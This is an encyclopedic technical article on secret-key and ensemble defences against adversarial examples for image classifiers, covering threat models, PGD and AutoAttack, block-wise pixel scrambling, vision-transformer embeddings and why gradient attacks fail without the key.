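# Secret keys and model ensembles as defences against adversarial attacks on image classifiers

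## Adversarial examples and what an attacker can know

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". In 2013 two research groups independently found a reliable way to alter pictures so that classifiers mislabel them, even though the pictures look unchanged to a person. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and other researchers have broken most of them.

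In a secret-key defence, the defender picks a short random value, the key, and uses it to scramble every image in a fixed way, both when training the classifier and when running it. An attacker without the key cannot reproduce the scrambling, and so has trouble working out which small changes to a picture would make the classifier mislabel it. Olga Taran and two colleagues at the University of Geneva introduced the idea in 2018, on small grey images of digits and clothes. MaungMaung AprilPyone and Hitoshi Kiya of Tokyo Metropolitan University extended it to colour photographs in 2020. Later work combined several classifiers, each with its own key, because a single keyed classifier was weak against attackers who only send it pictures and see its outputs. How strong these defences appear depends heavily on what one assumes the attacker has.

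### The perturbation budget

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define an adversarial example as an input that someone has designed to force an error. Taken alone, that is too loose to test anything, since anybody can "fool" a cat detector by painting over the cat. So researchers cap the size of the change. Write x for the picture, y for its true label, f for the classifier and δ for the change. The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier's answer moves away from y. The attacker's problem, in the form that AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, give it, is then:

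maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the classifier as wrong as possible while keeping ‖δ‖, the size of the change, no larger than the perturbation budget ε. In most of the experiments on keyed defences, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single pixel value. If the classifier mislabels the altered image x + δ, that image is an adversarial example.

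A digital colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3 percent of the range, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every number at once, and even a tiny image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. In an illustration by AprilPyone and Kiya, a network labels a photograph of a cat "tabby" with 47.96% confidence, but after a little added noise it labels the photograph "mosquito net" with 99.99% confidence.

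Real attackers do not have to respect such a budget. They can rotate a picture or put tape on a sign, so a classifier that withstands small bounded changes may still fail against them. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers are not limited to small changes, but argue that a classifier that fails against such changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### Gradients and PGD

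Attackers usually solve the maximisation with a gradient. The gradient of the loss for an image lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering the value would increase the loss. Anyone who has the network's weights, the numbers set during training, can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. Changing one pixel value slightly has very little effect, but thousands of such changes, each chosen to increase the loss, add up.

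Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. It starts from a random point inside the budget and then repeats one update:

new x = Π( x + α · sign(gradient) )

The attacker moves every pixel value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. The attacker recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats the process. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, with seven steps while training their network and twenty in their hardest test.

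"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture and finding that the final losses clustered tightly. It therefore conjectures that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. This assumes the attacker can compute the right gradient. A keyed defence scrambles the picture before it reaches the network, so an attacker with the wrong key computes the gradient of the wrong function.

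### What the attacker holds, and what the attacker can ask

Papers sort attackers into "white-box" (knows everything) and "black-box" (knows nothing, or only sees outputs). These terms cause problems for keyed defences because they don't distinguish what the attacker has (the algorithm, the weights, the key) from what queries the attacker can make to the running system.

The official taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates knowledge from query access. It lists query access as a capability and treats white-, grey- and black-box as grades of knowledge. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research), reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers and graded the attacker's query access. At the lowest level, the attacker cannot query the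 system before sending the final picture. Above that, the system returns only a label, or confidence scores for the top few labels, or scores for every label. The number of queries also matters, since a service may charge for them or limit their rate. Another *SoK* (2026), on attackers who collude, counts one query, a fixed number of queries and unlimited queries as different levels of access.

An attacker can query a model as often as they like without knowing its weights. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware, inside an encrypted enclave that hides its parameters.

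Four kinds of attack recur in the work on secret keys:

| Attack | What the attacker holds | What the attacker can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Full white-box | Algorithm, weights and key | Anything, since they can run the whole system themselves |
| Stolen-model setting | Algorithm and weights, but no key | Nothing under the correct key; they can run the weights with guessed keys |
| Query attack | No weights or key needed | Labels or scores for pictures of their choice |
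| Transfer attack | A different model that they obtained or trained themselves | Nothing before sending the final picture |

Real attackers can combine rows. Somebody who has stolen the weights may also have an account with the service.

An attacker's access to the model matters even when the defence has no secret key. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to make it more robust, and it labelled 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. Seven steps of PGD using the network's own weights cut its accuracy to 50.0%. When they ran the same attack, with the same perturbation budget, on an independently trained copy and tested the resulting images on the original network, its accuracy fell only to 64.2%. When the copy had been trained only on ordinary images, the original network's accuracy was still 86.0%.

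Papers use different names for the stolen-model setting. AprilPyone and Kiya call it white-box, and their attacker has the weights and the defence algorithm but only a guessed key. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) call a similar scenario grey-box. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can see the label for any input, but the definition does not include access to the weights. They also assume that protected servers or chips hide everything that happens inside the system. They need this assumption because, by their own account, an attacker who could see the scrambled image could easily find the key.

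Other papers use these terms differently. Vassilev and colleagues count an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not its training data as one kind of grey-box attacker. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the particular defence. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a "zero-knowledge" attacker can still send queries. Carlini and colleagues use the same term for an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and consider a test against such an attacker close to worthless. So "robust to white-box attacks" in the title or abstract of a keyed-defence paper usually means robust to an attacker who lacks the key, though this is worth checking in each paper.

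### Kerckhoffs's principle

The justification for withholding the key from the attacker comes from cryptography. In the nineteenth century Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military communication, argued that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Taran and colleagues base their proposal on this principle. They object that in most earlier defences the attacker knew as much as the defender or could easily find out. A key gives the defender information the attacker lacks, and they doubt that any algorithm can be secure without some secret.

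The principle rules out hiding the method and hoping that nobody works it out. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) acknowledges that hiding a design can make an attacker's job harder, but argues that decades of experience have shown that opacity indirectly weakens designs. A defender who publishes the scrambling algorithm and keeps only the key secret follows the principle.

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small secret even in a white-box evaluation, which helps explain why AprilPyone and Kiya use the term. But Carlini and colleagues require that the secret be easy to replace if it leaks, and that an attacker be unable to extract any information about it by querying the system. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to the network's output, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output from the actual output.

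AprilPyone and Kiya claim that their key is both replaceable and resistant to extraction. The first claim is overstated, because changing the key means retraining the network, which takes much more work than changing a password. They also state that an attacker cannot recover the key from the training data or the model, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

Even if both conditions hold, a classifier can fail while its key stays perfectly secret, because the attacker needs only a wrong label. Unlike a cipher, which only has to be unreadable without the key, a classifier has to return labels to people who don't have the key.

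### Who supplies the key

AprilPyone and Kiya describe two ways of deploying a keyed classifier. In one, the provider holds the key and the system scrambles each incoming picture, so the sender never handles the key. Their example is a self-driving car. Taran and colleagues also had self-driving cars in mind and wanted each car to have its own key, which would require training a separate classifier for each one.

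In the other deployment, the user supplies the key along with the picture, as a customer of an online vision service might. Someone without the key can still send pictures, but the classifier computes its answers with the wrong key, so they are of little use. The drawback is that every legitimate customer has the key and could leak it or become an attacker.

A provider-held key is more convenient but much more exposed to attack, because the system applies the correct key to every query, including the attacker's. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which describes a different keyed defence that builds the key into the network's layers, acknowledges that an opponent with access to the protected system can observe its inputs and outputs and construct adversarial examples by standard optimisation. According to the paper, these examples still will not transfer to another system with a different key.

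AprilPyone and Kiya's threat model leaves this case out. They assume that the attacker never sees the model's output under the correct key, and their "black-box" attackers query the system with keys of their own. Their black-box results therefore apply to the deployment where users supply the key, but not to the car.

### Robust accuracy, attack success rate and AutoAttack

Papers in this field report most results as robust accuracy or attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of pictures labelled correctly before the attack that the classifier gets wrong under attack. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and an attack causes errors on 45 of those, the attack success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 45%.

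A classifier can have a low attack success rate and still be inaccurate. In 2020, AprilPyone and Kiya trained a network with pixels shuffled inside blocks 16 pixels wide. PGD attacks on it succeeded only 3.42% of the time, but it labelled just 76.22% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 95.45% for an unprotected network. For this reason, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) want papers to report accuracy with and without an attack, under equal budgets, in their survey of twenty years of the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

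Both numbers are only as good as the attack behind them. PGD can fail for dull reasons, such as a badly chosen step size, or a network so confident that its gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to take such choices out of the tester's hands. It bundles four attacks, and a picture counts as safe only if it survives all of them:

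- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- APGD-T works the same way but pushes towards chosen wrong labels, with a loss function that does not fade when the network is very confident.
- FAB-T also uses gradients, and looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It sends up to 5,000 queries per picture and keeps the changes that help.

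Croce and Hein ran the bundle of attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They present the bundle as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

For a keyed classifier, the mix of attacks in AutoAttack matters more than their strength. Three of the four need gradients, which an attacker without the key cannot compute properly, while the fourth, Square Attack, needs only the classifier's outputs. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) reports results for a single keyed network on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and pixels again shuffled in blocks 16 wide. The network's accuracy was 97.69% on clean images and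 93.78% under APGD-CE, which uses gradients, but only 0.43% under Square Attack, so its AutoAttack score was also 0.43%.

In the 2020 experiments, AprilPyone and Kiya ran a query attack called SPSA on their own network with 16-pixel blocks, and it succeeded on 3.37% of pictures. The networks and attacks differ from those in 2024, so this is not a controlled comparison. One relevant difference is that the 2020 attackers queried with the wrong key, whereas in 2024 the system applied the right key for them.

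## How a secret key is built into an image classifier

A keyed classifier is an ordinary network with a scrambling step in front of it. Taran and colleagues write this as E(P(x, k)), where P transforms the image x using the key k and E is the network. The defender trains E on the transformed images with their usual labels, and does not need to change the architecture or the training procedure.

The key is usually a seed, a number that sets the starting state of a pseudo-random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so the defender can store only the seed and regenerate the scrambling for each image.

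The network adapts to the scrambling during training. *Beyond Classification* (2026), which compares how well networks learn from images scrambled for privacy, also uses the same key for training and testing. It notes that the models may rely on patterns specific to that key. A defender wants this reliance because it makes the network do badly on images scrambled under another key.

Taran and colleagues require that the transformation not depend on the training data, since an attacker with the same data could otherwise learn it too. They would also prefer one that nobody can invert or differentiate, though they do not insist. The transformation they tested, a permutation, is both invertible and differentiable, so all the attacker lacks is the knowledge of which permutation it is. Maung Maung (2022), in *A Study on Defense Against Adversarial Examples and Unauthorized Access*, adds a practical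 rule: the system should never save the transformed images. (Maung Maung is the AprilPyone of the 2020 paper; the name appears in several forms.)

### Permuting the whole image

In the 2018 version, the keyed transformation is very simple. The key determines one random reordering of all 784 pixels in a grey 28 × 28 image. Taran and colleagues tested it on two standard collections, MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). Another early design, *PPD* (Permutation Phase Defense, 2018), combined a secret permutation with a second step that turns pixel values into phases.

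The method does badly on photographs. AprilPyone and Kiya trained a network on CIFAR-10 images permuted this way, and it labelled 65.16% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.45% for an unprotected network. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 73.70% to 9.99%. That is better than the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but too low for practical use.

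A convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time, begins by detecting edges and textures in small neighbourhoods of pixels. This works because adjacent pixels in a photograph tend to be related. After a whole-image permutation, adjacent pixels can come from anywhere in the picture. Maung Maung describes this as a contradiction in the whole approach, because encryption destroys the correlation between pixels that convolutional networks work best with. The permutation doesn't delete any information, and anyone with the key could reverse it, but the network has no easy way to do so. Permuted digits are probably easier to classify than permuted photographs because digits are centred and similar in size, so even a single pixel's value gives a good deal of information about the label.

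### Transforming inside blocks

AprilPyone and Kiya cut the image into square blocks M pixels wide and scramble the contents of each block without moving the blocks. They took the idea from learnable image encryption, a family of methods that hide the content of photographs from a cloud service while still letting a network train on them. An adversarial defence only needs the network to be able to train on the scrambled images.

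Each pixel has three colour values, so a block of M × M pixels holds p = 3M² values. At M = 4, a CIFAR-10 image becomes 64 blocks of 48 values each. The system lists each block's values, applies one of three keyed changes to the list, using the same change for every block, and then rearranges the list into a square block.

**Pixel shuffling.** The key generates a random order v of the p positions, and the value at position k moves to position v_k:

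x′(v_k) = x(k)

The name is slightly misleading because the list contains the red, green and blue values together. Shuffling can turn the red value of one pixel into the blue value of another, which breaks up colours as well as shapes.

**Bit flipping** uses the key to generate a list of p zeros and ones, half of each. Wherever the list has a one, the system subtracts the pixel value from 255, so 120 becomes 135 and 0 becomes 255. In binary, this flips all eight bits. Half the values are inverted, as in a photographic negative, but none of them move. *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019) had already used a related operation, key-based sign flipping, alongside permutation.

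**FFX encryption.** The key again selects half the positions, and the system encrypts the values there. FFX is a format-preserving cipher, so its output has the same form as its input, here a three-digit number. Using a password separate from the key, it turns each value from 0 to 255 into a number from 0 to 999. The system then divides all the values by the largest one to return to the usual scale of 0 to 1, which squeezes the unencrypted values into roughly the bottom quarter of the range.

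FFX has only 256 possible inputs, so the system encrypts each one once and stores the results. In effect, FFX is a lookup table applied at half the positions. Unlike bit flipping, it does not keep similar brightnesses together, so 120 and 121 can be encrypted to very different values.

### Block size and accuracy

AprilPyone and Kiya trained a ResNet-18, a medium-sized convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with each method. Its accuracy on clean test images was as follows, against 95.45% without a key:

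| Block size M | Values per block | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 94.45% | 95.32% | 93.67% |
| 4 | 48 | 91.84% | 93.41% | 92.30% |
| 8 | 192 | 85.12% | 91.54% | 91.99% |
| 16 | 768 | 76.22% | 92.68% | 91.38% |

Pixel shuffling performs steadily worse as the blocks grow. Maung Maung points out that permuting the whole image is the same method with one block the size of the image, so its 65.16% continues the trend.

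Shuffling pixels within small blocks lowers accuracy only slightly because the blocks themselves stay in place. At M = 4, a CIFAR-10 image is still an 8 × 8 grid of blocks in the right order, with a cat's ear above its eye. The values within a block also come from one small patch of the photograph and tend to be similar, and Maung Maung suggests this remaining correlation as a possible reason for the high accuracy. Using the same internal order for every block should help too, since what the network learns about one block applies to the others. At M = 16 the image has only four blocks, so little of the layout remains beyond which quarter each pixel came from.

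Bit flipping and FFX never move a value, and their accuracy depends much less on block size. AprilPyone and Kiya still chose M = 4 for all three methods after weighing accuracy against resistance to attack. On ImageNet, using the larger ResNet-50, M = 4 gave an accuracy of 72.41% for shuffling, 72.63% for flipping and 72.18% for FFX, all within two percentage points of the unprotected model's 73.70%. An ImageNet photograph is several times wider than a CIFAR-10 image, so a block four pixels wide covers a much smaller part of it.

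The loss of accuracy also depends on the network and how it is trained. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, trained a much larger network on CIFAR-10 images shuffled in 4 × 4 blocks, with stronger data augmentation. It reached about 97% accuracy, roughly the same as an unprotected network of that kind.

### Counting the keys

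For pixel shuffling, the number of possible keys is the number of ways to order p values:

p! = p × (p − 1) × … × 1

For bit flipping and FFX, it is the number of ways to choose half of the p positions:

p! / ((p/2)! × (p/2)!)

At M = 2 a block has 12 values, which gives 479,001,600 shuffling keys but only 924 flipping keys. A person could try all 924 by hand, and a program could try all 479 million. At M = 4 there are about 10⁶¹ shuffling keys and 3 × 10¹³ flipping keys. The usual recommendation for a cipher is 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸, which shuffling far exceeds but flipping falls well short of.

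The blocks that reduce accuracy least also allow the fewest keys. One remedy is to shuffle and flip the same block. Maung Maung counts p! × 2ᵖ combined keys, where the 2ᵖ comes from dropping the rule that exactly half the positions must flip. The total is about 2 × 10¹² keys at M = 2 and 3 × 10⁷⁵ at M = 4, reportedly without a loss of accuracy.

These formulas count all possible scramblings, but the number that the keys can produce may be smaller. If a 64-bit seed generates the permutation, as it did when Rusu and colleagues rebuilt pixel shuffling, at most 2⁶⁴ permutations (about 2 × 10¹⁹) can occur, however large p! is. A careful defender would use a longer seed to raise this limit.

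The count for FFX, by contrast, seems too low because it ignores the password. AprilPyone and Kiya say that the password does not matter, since the cipher always works on three digits. Their reasoning is hard to follow, because a different password would produce a different table, and there are a great many possible tables.

Even if there are too many keys to try them all, an attacker who has the weights may be able to search more efficiently by improving a wrong key bit by bit.

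### Why vision transformers suit keys

A vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, already splits each image into square blocks called patches, typically 16 pixels wide. It writes out each patch as a list x of 768 values and multiplies this list by a learned matrix E, called the patch embedding. It then adds a learned vector, the position embedding, to record where the patch came from. The rest of the network works only with the resulting vectors.

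Qi, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using Vision Transformer*, observed that this design can absorb block-wise scrambling. Suppose the blocks and the patches are the same size. Shuffling a block then only reorders the entries of x, and reordering the rows of E to match cancels the effect. If Π is the matrix that performs the permutation,

(xΠ)(Π⁻¹E) = xE

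and everything after the first layer receives the same numbers as before. A convolutional network has no such clean solution, because its first filters slide across the borders between blocks.

*Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer* (Kiya, Iijima and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to bit flipping. Before an image enters the network, a normalisation step rescales its pixel values to run from −1 to 1. On that scale, flipping a value changes its sign. For example, 120 becomes about −0.059, and its flipped version, 135, becomes about +0.059. Changing the sign of the matching rows of E cancels the flip. The network also works when whole blocks are moved, provided the position embeddings move with them. The method does not work for FFX, because no matrix can undo an arbitrary lookup table.

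Kiya and colleagues used this to add a key to a finished model without retraining. They took a vision transformer trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, and used a key to rearrange its embeddings. On images scrambled with the same key, its accuracy was 99.03%, exactly as before. On unscrambled images it was 9.06%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With all three operations and 16-pixel blocks, there are about 2⁸²³⁷ possible keys. Changing the key only requires rearranging the weights again.

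However, this exact equivalence is a serious problem for an adversarial defence. The keyed model gives a scrambled image the same answer that the original model gives the plain one. Any adversarial example that fools the original therefore also fools the keyed system, and an attacker who has the original does not need the key. The equivalence is an advantage for Kiya and colleagues' aims, which were to hide images from an untrusted provider and to make a stolen model useless without its key. A defender against adversarial examples needs a network that makes different mistakes from the unkeyed one, and so has to train it on scrambled images.

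That training lowers accuracy even for a vision transformer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on images with their blocks rearranged and the pixels inside each block shuffled. Its accuracy was 96.64% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.11% on plain images, and 84.42% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, compared with 92.48%. Rearranging the embeddings could have undone this scrambling perfectly, so the lost accuracy must come from the training and not from missing information.

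Pre-trained vision transformers also made keyed classifiers practical on ImageNet. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) took a model trained on about 14 million images and fine-tuned it on shuffled images. Clean accuracy was 83.40%, 82.62% and 82.02% at block sizes of 4, 8 and 16, compared with 85.10% for the unkeyed model. Accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points from the smallest blocks to the largest, whereas the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost more than 15 points over the same range.

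Like Taran and colleagues, MaungMaung and colleagues want a separate key for each device, so that an attacker who takes one apart cannot use the results against the others. The amount of training needed for each extra key therefore matters. Fine-tuning the whole model took about 15 hours on four A100 graphics processors. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains small additions to them, here 1.38 million parameters compared with 86.57 million for the full model. This took about 20 hours on a single processor and gave accuracies between 79.71% and 81.12%, but the resulting models were much weaker against attackers who fine-tuned their own copies. The same three researchers had earlier tried a method that needed less computation in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023), retraining only the patch embedding and the final classification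 layer. With a smaller network and blocks 7 pixels wide, that gave an accuracy of 71.98%.

### LINAC: a small network for every image

Rusu and colleagues, at DeepMind, proposed a keyed transformation that doesn't rearrange pixels at all. LINAC, short for Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding, trains a small neural network on each image separately. This small network takes the coordinates of a pixel as input and has to output that pixel's colour. After enough training, its weights amount to an approximate copy of the picture. For a CIFAR-10 image the procedure is:

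1. The key, a secret 64-bit integer, seeds a random number generator, which produces the starting weights of a network with five hidden layers of 256 units each.
2. The network trains on the image's 1,024 pixels, 32 at a time, in an order that the same generator determines. Training stops after ten passes, or 320 updates.
3. The system feeds in the coordinates of every pixel once more. It ignores the colours that come out and records the 256 activations (intermediate values) in the middle hidden layer.
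4. These activations form a new image, still 32 × 32 but with 256 channels where the original had three. A large standard classifier learns to label images in this form.

Many different sets of weights can reproduce the same picture, and the starting weights influence which set training reaches. The activations therefore depend on the key as well as the image. Training starts from the same weights and uses the same pixel order for every image, so the activations are comparable across images. Rusu and colleagues report as a new finding that a classifier can learn from such activations, provided the starting weights are shared.

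LINAC's encoding is lossy because the small networks are trained for only ten passes and the classifier uses their middle layer instead of their output colours. Any protection LINAC has comes from those two choices, which lowered accuracy on clean images to 93.08%. When Rusu and colleagues trained the networks for 100 passes and used the output colours, they got precise copies of the images, and the classifier scored 96.91% on clean images but had no protection.

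LINAC roughly doubles the computation needed to classify an image, whereas block shuffling adds almost nothing to the running time. This is because fitting LINAC's small network to one tiny image takes about as much computation as running the large classifier. Rusu and colleagues left larger images for future work. They claim only that LINAC hinders attacks, not that it makes the classifier robust, and their own attack with a learned stand-in for the secret step often succeeded.

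### Keys inside the network or in its output

A defender can also apply the key inside the network instead of to the image. Maung Maung applied block-wise shuffling to feature maps, the grids of intermediate values that a convolutional network passes from layer to layer, and trained the network with the shuffling in place. This was meant to control access to the model, so that someone who steals the weights but lacks the key gets poor predictions.

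*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) describes a key that reorders and rescales the network's internal channels, with compensating changes elsewhere that keep the outputs exactly the same. The key is stored in a protected area of the hardware. The design is meant to defend against attackers who tamper with the weights and need to find the most sensitive ones. Because the outputs do not change, an image that fooled the original network will still fool this one, as with the rearranged vision transformer.

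*Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2018) puts the key in the labels. The defender assigns each class a random string of bits and trains the network to produce the right string, whereas an ordinary classifier has one output per class. The key is the table that links strings to classes, which the defender keeps secret along with the weights of the final layer. If the output matches no string in the table, the system rejects the image as adversarial instead of classifying it.

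Each bit position divides the classes into two groups. With m classes there are 2^(m−1) − 1 possible divisions, or 511 for ten classes, and each added bit multiplies the number of possible tables. On MNIST, the keyed network labelled 98.62% of clean images correctly, against 99.25% for the ordinary one. An image counted as correct only if the whole string matched, so longer strings were harder to get right, and accuracy fell from 98.7% with 5 bits to 97.7% with 60. But Zhao and colleagues found that longer strings caught more adversarial examples.

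## Why gradient attacks fail without the key

An attacker who has stolen the weights but not the key can still compute gradients, but they will be wrong. For pixel shuffling, simple algebra shows exactly how they are wrong.

### The gradient of a keyed classifier

Write the picture as a list x of pixel values and the secret permutation as a matrix P, so that Px is the shuffled picture. (If the system shuffles inside blocks, P moves values only within their own blocks.) The defended classifier F is the network f applied to the shuffled picture:

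F(x) = f(Px)

Suppose the key moves pixel 3 to position 4. Raising pixel 3 of the original picture then has the same effect as raising position 4 of the shuffled one, so the gradient of F at pixel 3 equals the gradient of f at position 4. The same holds for every other pixel, and the chain rule puts this in one line:

∇F(x) = Pᵀ ∇f(Px)

Pᵀ, the transpose of P, is the permutation that undoes P. Someone with the key shuffles the picture, runs the backward pass, and moves each entry of the gradient back to the pixel it belongs to. An attacker who guesses a different permutation Q computes this instead:

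Qᵀ ∇f(Qx)

An attacker who uses a wrong key Q gets the wrong gradient for two reasons. The network receives Qx, an image scrambled in a way it was not trained on, so the attacker computes the gradient at the wrong point. Qᵀ then sends the entries of that gradient back to the wrong pixels.

The first error is large in practice, because keyed networks often cannot recognise pictures scrambled with another key. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) found that accuracy dropped severely under an incorrect key, and proposed using this to make stolen models worthless. Rusu and colleagues tested 100,000 random keys on their LINAC classifier, using 100 pictures for each. Accuracy was over 93% with the right key, but averaged about 30% with the random keys and reached 57% with the best of them.

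### A four-pixel example

Take a picture with four pixels, each with the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier multiplies the transformed pixels by 4, −1, 2 and −3 and adds up the results. If this score is positive it answers "cat", and otherwise "dog". The secret key swaps the last two pixels, so in terms of the original picture the score is

F(x) = 4x₁ − x₂ − 3x₃ + 2x₄

When every pixel is 0.5, the score is 1 and the classifier outputs "cat". The attacker wants to lower the score and may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.11, so they move each pixel against the sign of its gradient.

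| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | True change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with the key | 4 | −1 | −3 | 2 | |
| Step with the key | −0.11 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.11 | −1.1 |
| Gradient without the swap | 4 | −1 | 2 | −3 | |
| Step without the swap | −0.11 | +0.11 | −0.11 | +0.11 | 0 |

The step computed with the key lowers the score to −0.1, which changes the label to "dog". The step computed without the swap leaves the score unchanged, because the changes to the first two pixels lower it by 0.55 and the changes to the last two raise it by 0.55. The attacker still calculates a fall of 1.1, and will only notice the mistake if they can send the picture to the real system.

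Only the second error occurs here, because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. In a real network, both errors affect the attacker.

A wrong guess can still lower the score, because the step depends only on the signs of the gradient. Of the 24 possible orders of four pixels, four put both positive weights on pixels 1 and 4 and so give the full drop of 1.1. Another four lower the score by 0.44, eight leave it unchanged, and eight raise it. The average change is zero. Guesses that get every sign right are very rare in larger blocks. If a block of 48 values has 24 positive and 24 negative weights, about one guess in 3 × 10¹³ does so.

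### PGD against single keyed models

In their main 2020 experiments, AprilPyone and Kiya ran PGD on CIFAR-10 in the stolen-model setting, with a budget of 8/255 and 50 steps of 2/255 from a random starting point. On the undefended network, the attack succeeded on 100% of the pictures. On the keyed networks, its success rates over 1,000 correctly classified pictures were:

| Block size M | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
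|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.80% | 9.62% | 1.77% |
| 4 | 3.30% | 4.64% | 1.96% |
| 8 | 4.00% | 84.34% | 1.41% |
| 16 | 3.42% | 98.98% | 1.60% |

On ImageNet at M = 4, the rates were 5.69% for shuffling, 6.56% for flipping and 3.77% for FFX, again compared with 100% for the undefended network.

Shuffling is weakest at M = 2, probably because a wrong key puts a larger share of the values in their correct places. A random permutation leaves one value in its correct place on average, whatever the size of the block, which is one value in 12 at M = 2 and one in 48 at M = 4.

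The collapse of bit flipping in larger blocks is more surprising, since there are over 10²²⁹ possible flipping keys at M = 16. It probably happens because convolutional filters apply the same weights at every position in the image. With small blocks, the pattern of flipped values repeats every few pixels, and the filters can adapt to it. A CIFAR-10 image is only two blocks wide at M = 16, so the pattern under a filter differs at almost every position, and the network probably learns to classify images under any pattern. The key would then hardly matter, and a gradient computed under the wrong key would be nearly as good as the real one. Results from the query attack SPSA support this explanation. It also used a wrong key and succeeded on 98.24% of images, which would be hard if the network's outputs under a wrong key were meaningless.

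So a huge number of keys gives no protection unless the network's behaviour actually depends on which one it gets.

An earlier paper, *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), tested two attacks without the key on a network with pixels shuffled in 4 × 4 blocks. The first was ordinary PGD. The second shuffled the picture with a guessed key, ran PGD on it and then unshuffled the result. With 40 steps, a random start and a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 89.31% under the first attack and 89.66% under the second, against 91.55% on clean pictures. The second attack follows the gradient Qᵀ∇f(Qx) exactly, so it has both errors, and its failure to improve on the first is unsurprising.

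At four times that budget, 32/255, the two attacks cut accuracy to 63.23% and 61.60%. Much of this damage may have come from random noise, which an attacker can add without a gradient. With 20 steps of ordinary PGD, accuracy was 84.72% when the attack started from the clean image, but 66.45% when it started from a random point inside the budget.

AprilPyone and Kiya also compared their models with adversarially trained networks and concluded that a key works much better. On CIFAR-10, FFX at M = 4 had a robust accuracy of 91.48%, compared with 46.44% for a network trained with a fast form of adversarial training. This comparison favours the key, because the attacker had the correct gradient for the adversarially trained network but an incorrect one for the keyed network.

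Later tests on ImageNet are consistent with the 2020 results for attackers who lack the key. In 2023, MaungMaung and colleagues used AutoAttack to make adversarial examples on the public, unkeyed model that they had fine-tuned to produce their keyed vision transformers. These examples had little effect on the keyed models. Examples made on a copy fine-tuned with a guessed key had even less effect on the fully fine-tuned models.

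### Obfuscated gradients

By 2020, researchers had good reason to distrust any defence that PGD failed to break. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven of them seemed strong because of obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but the defence's design left attackers without a useful gradient. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

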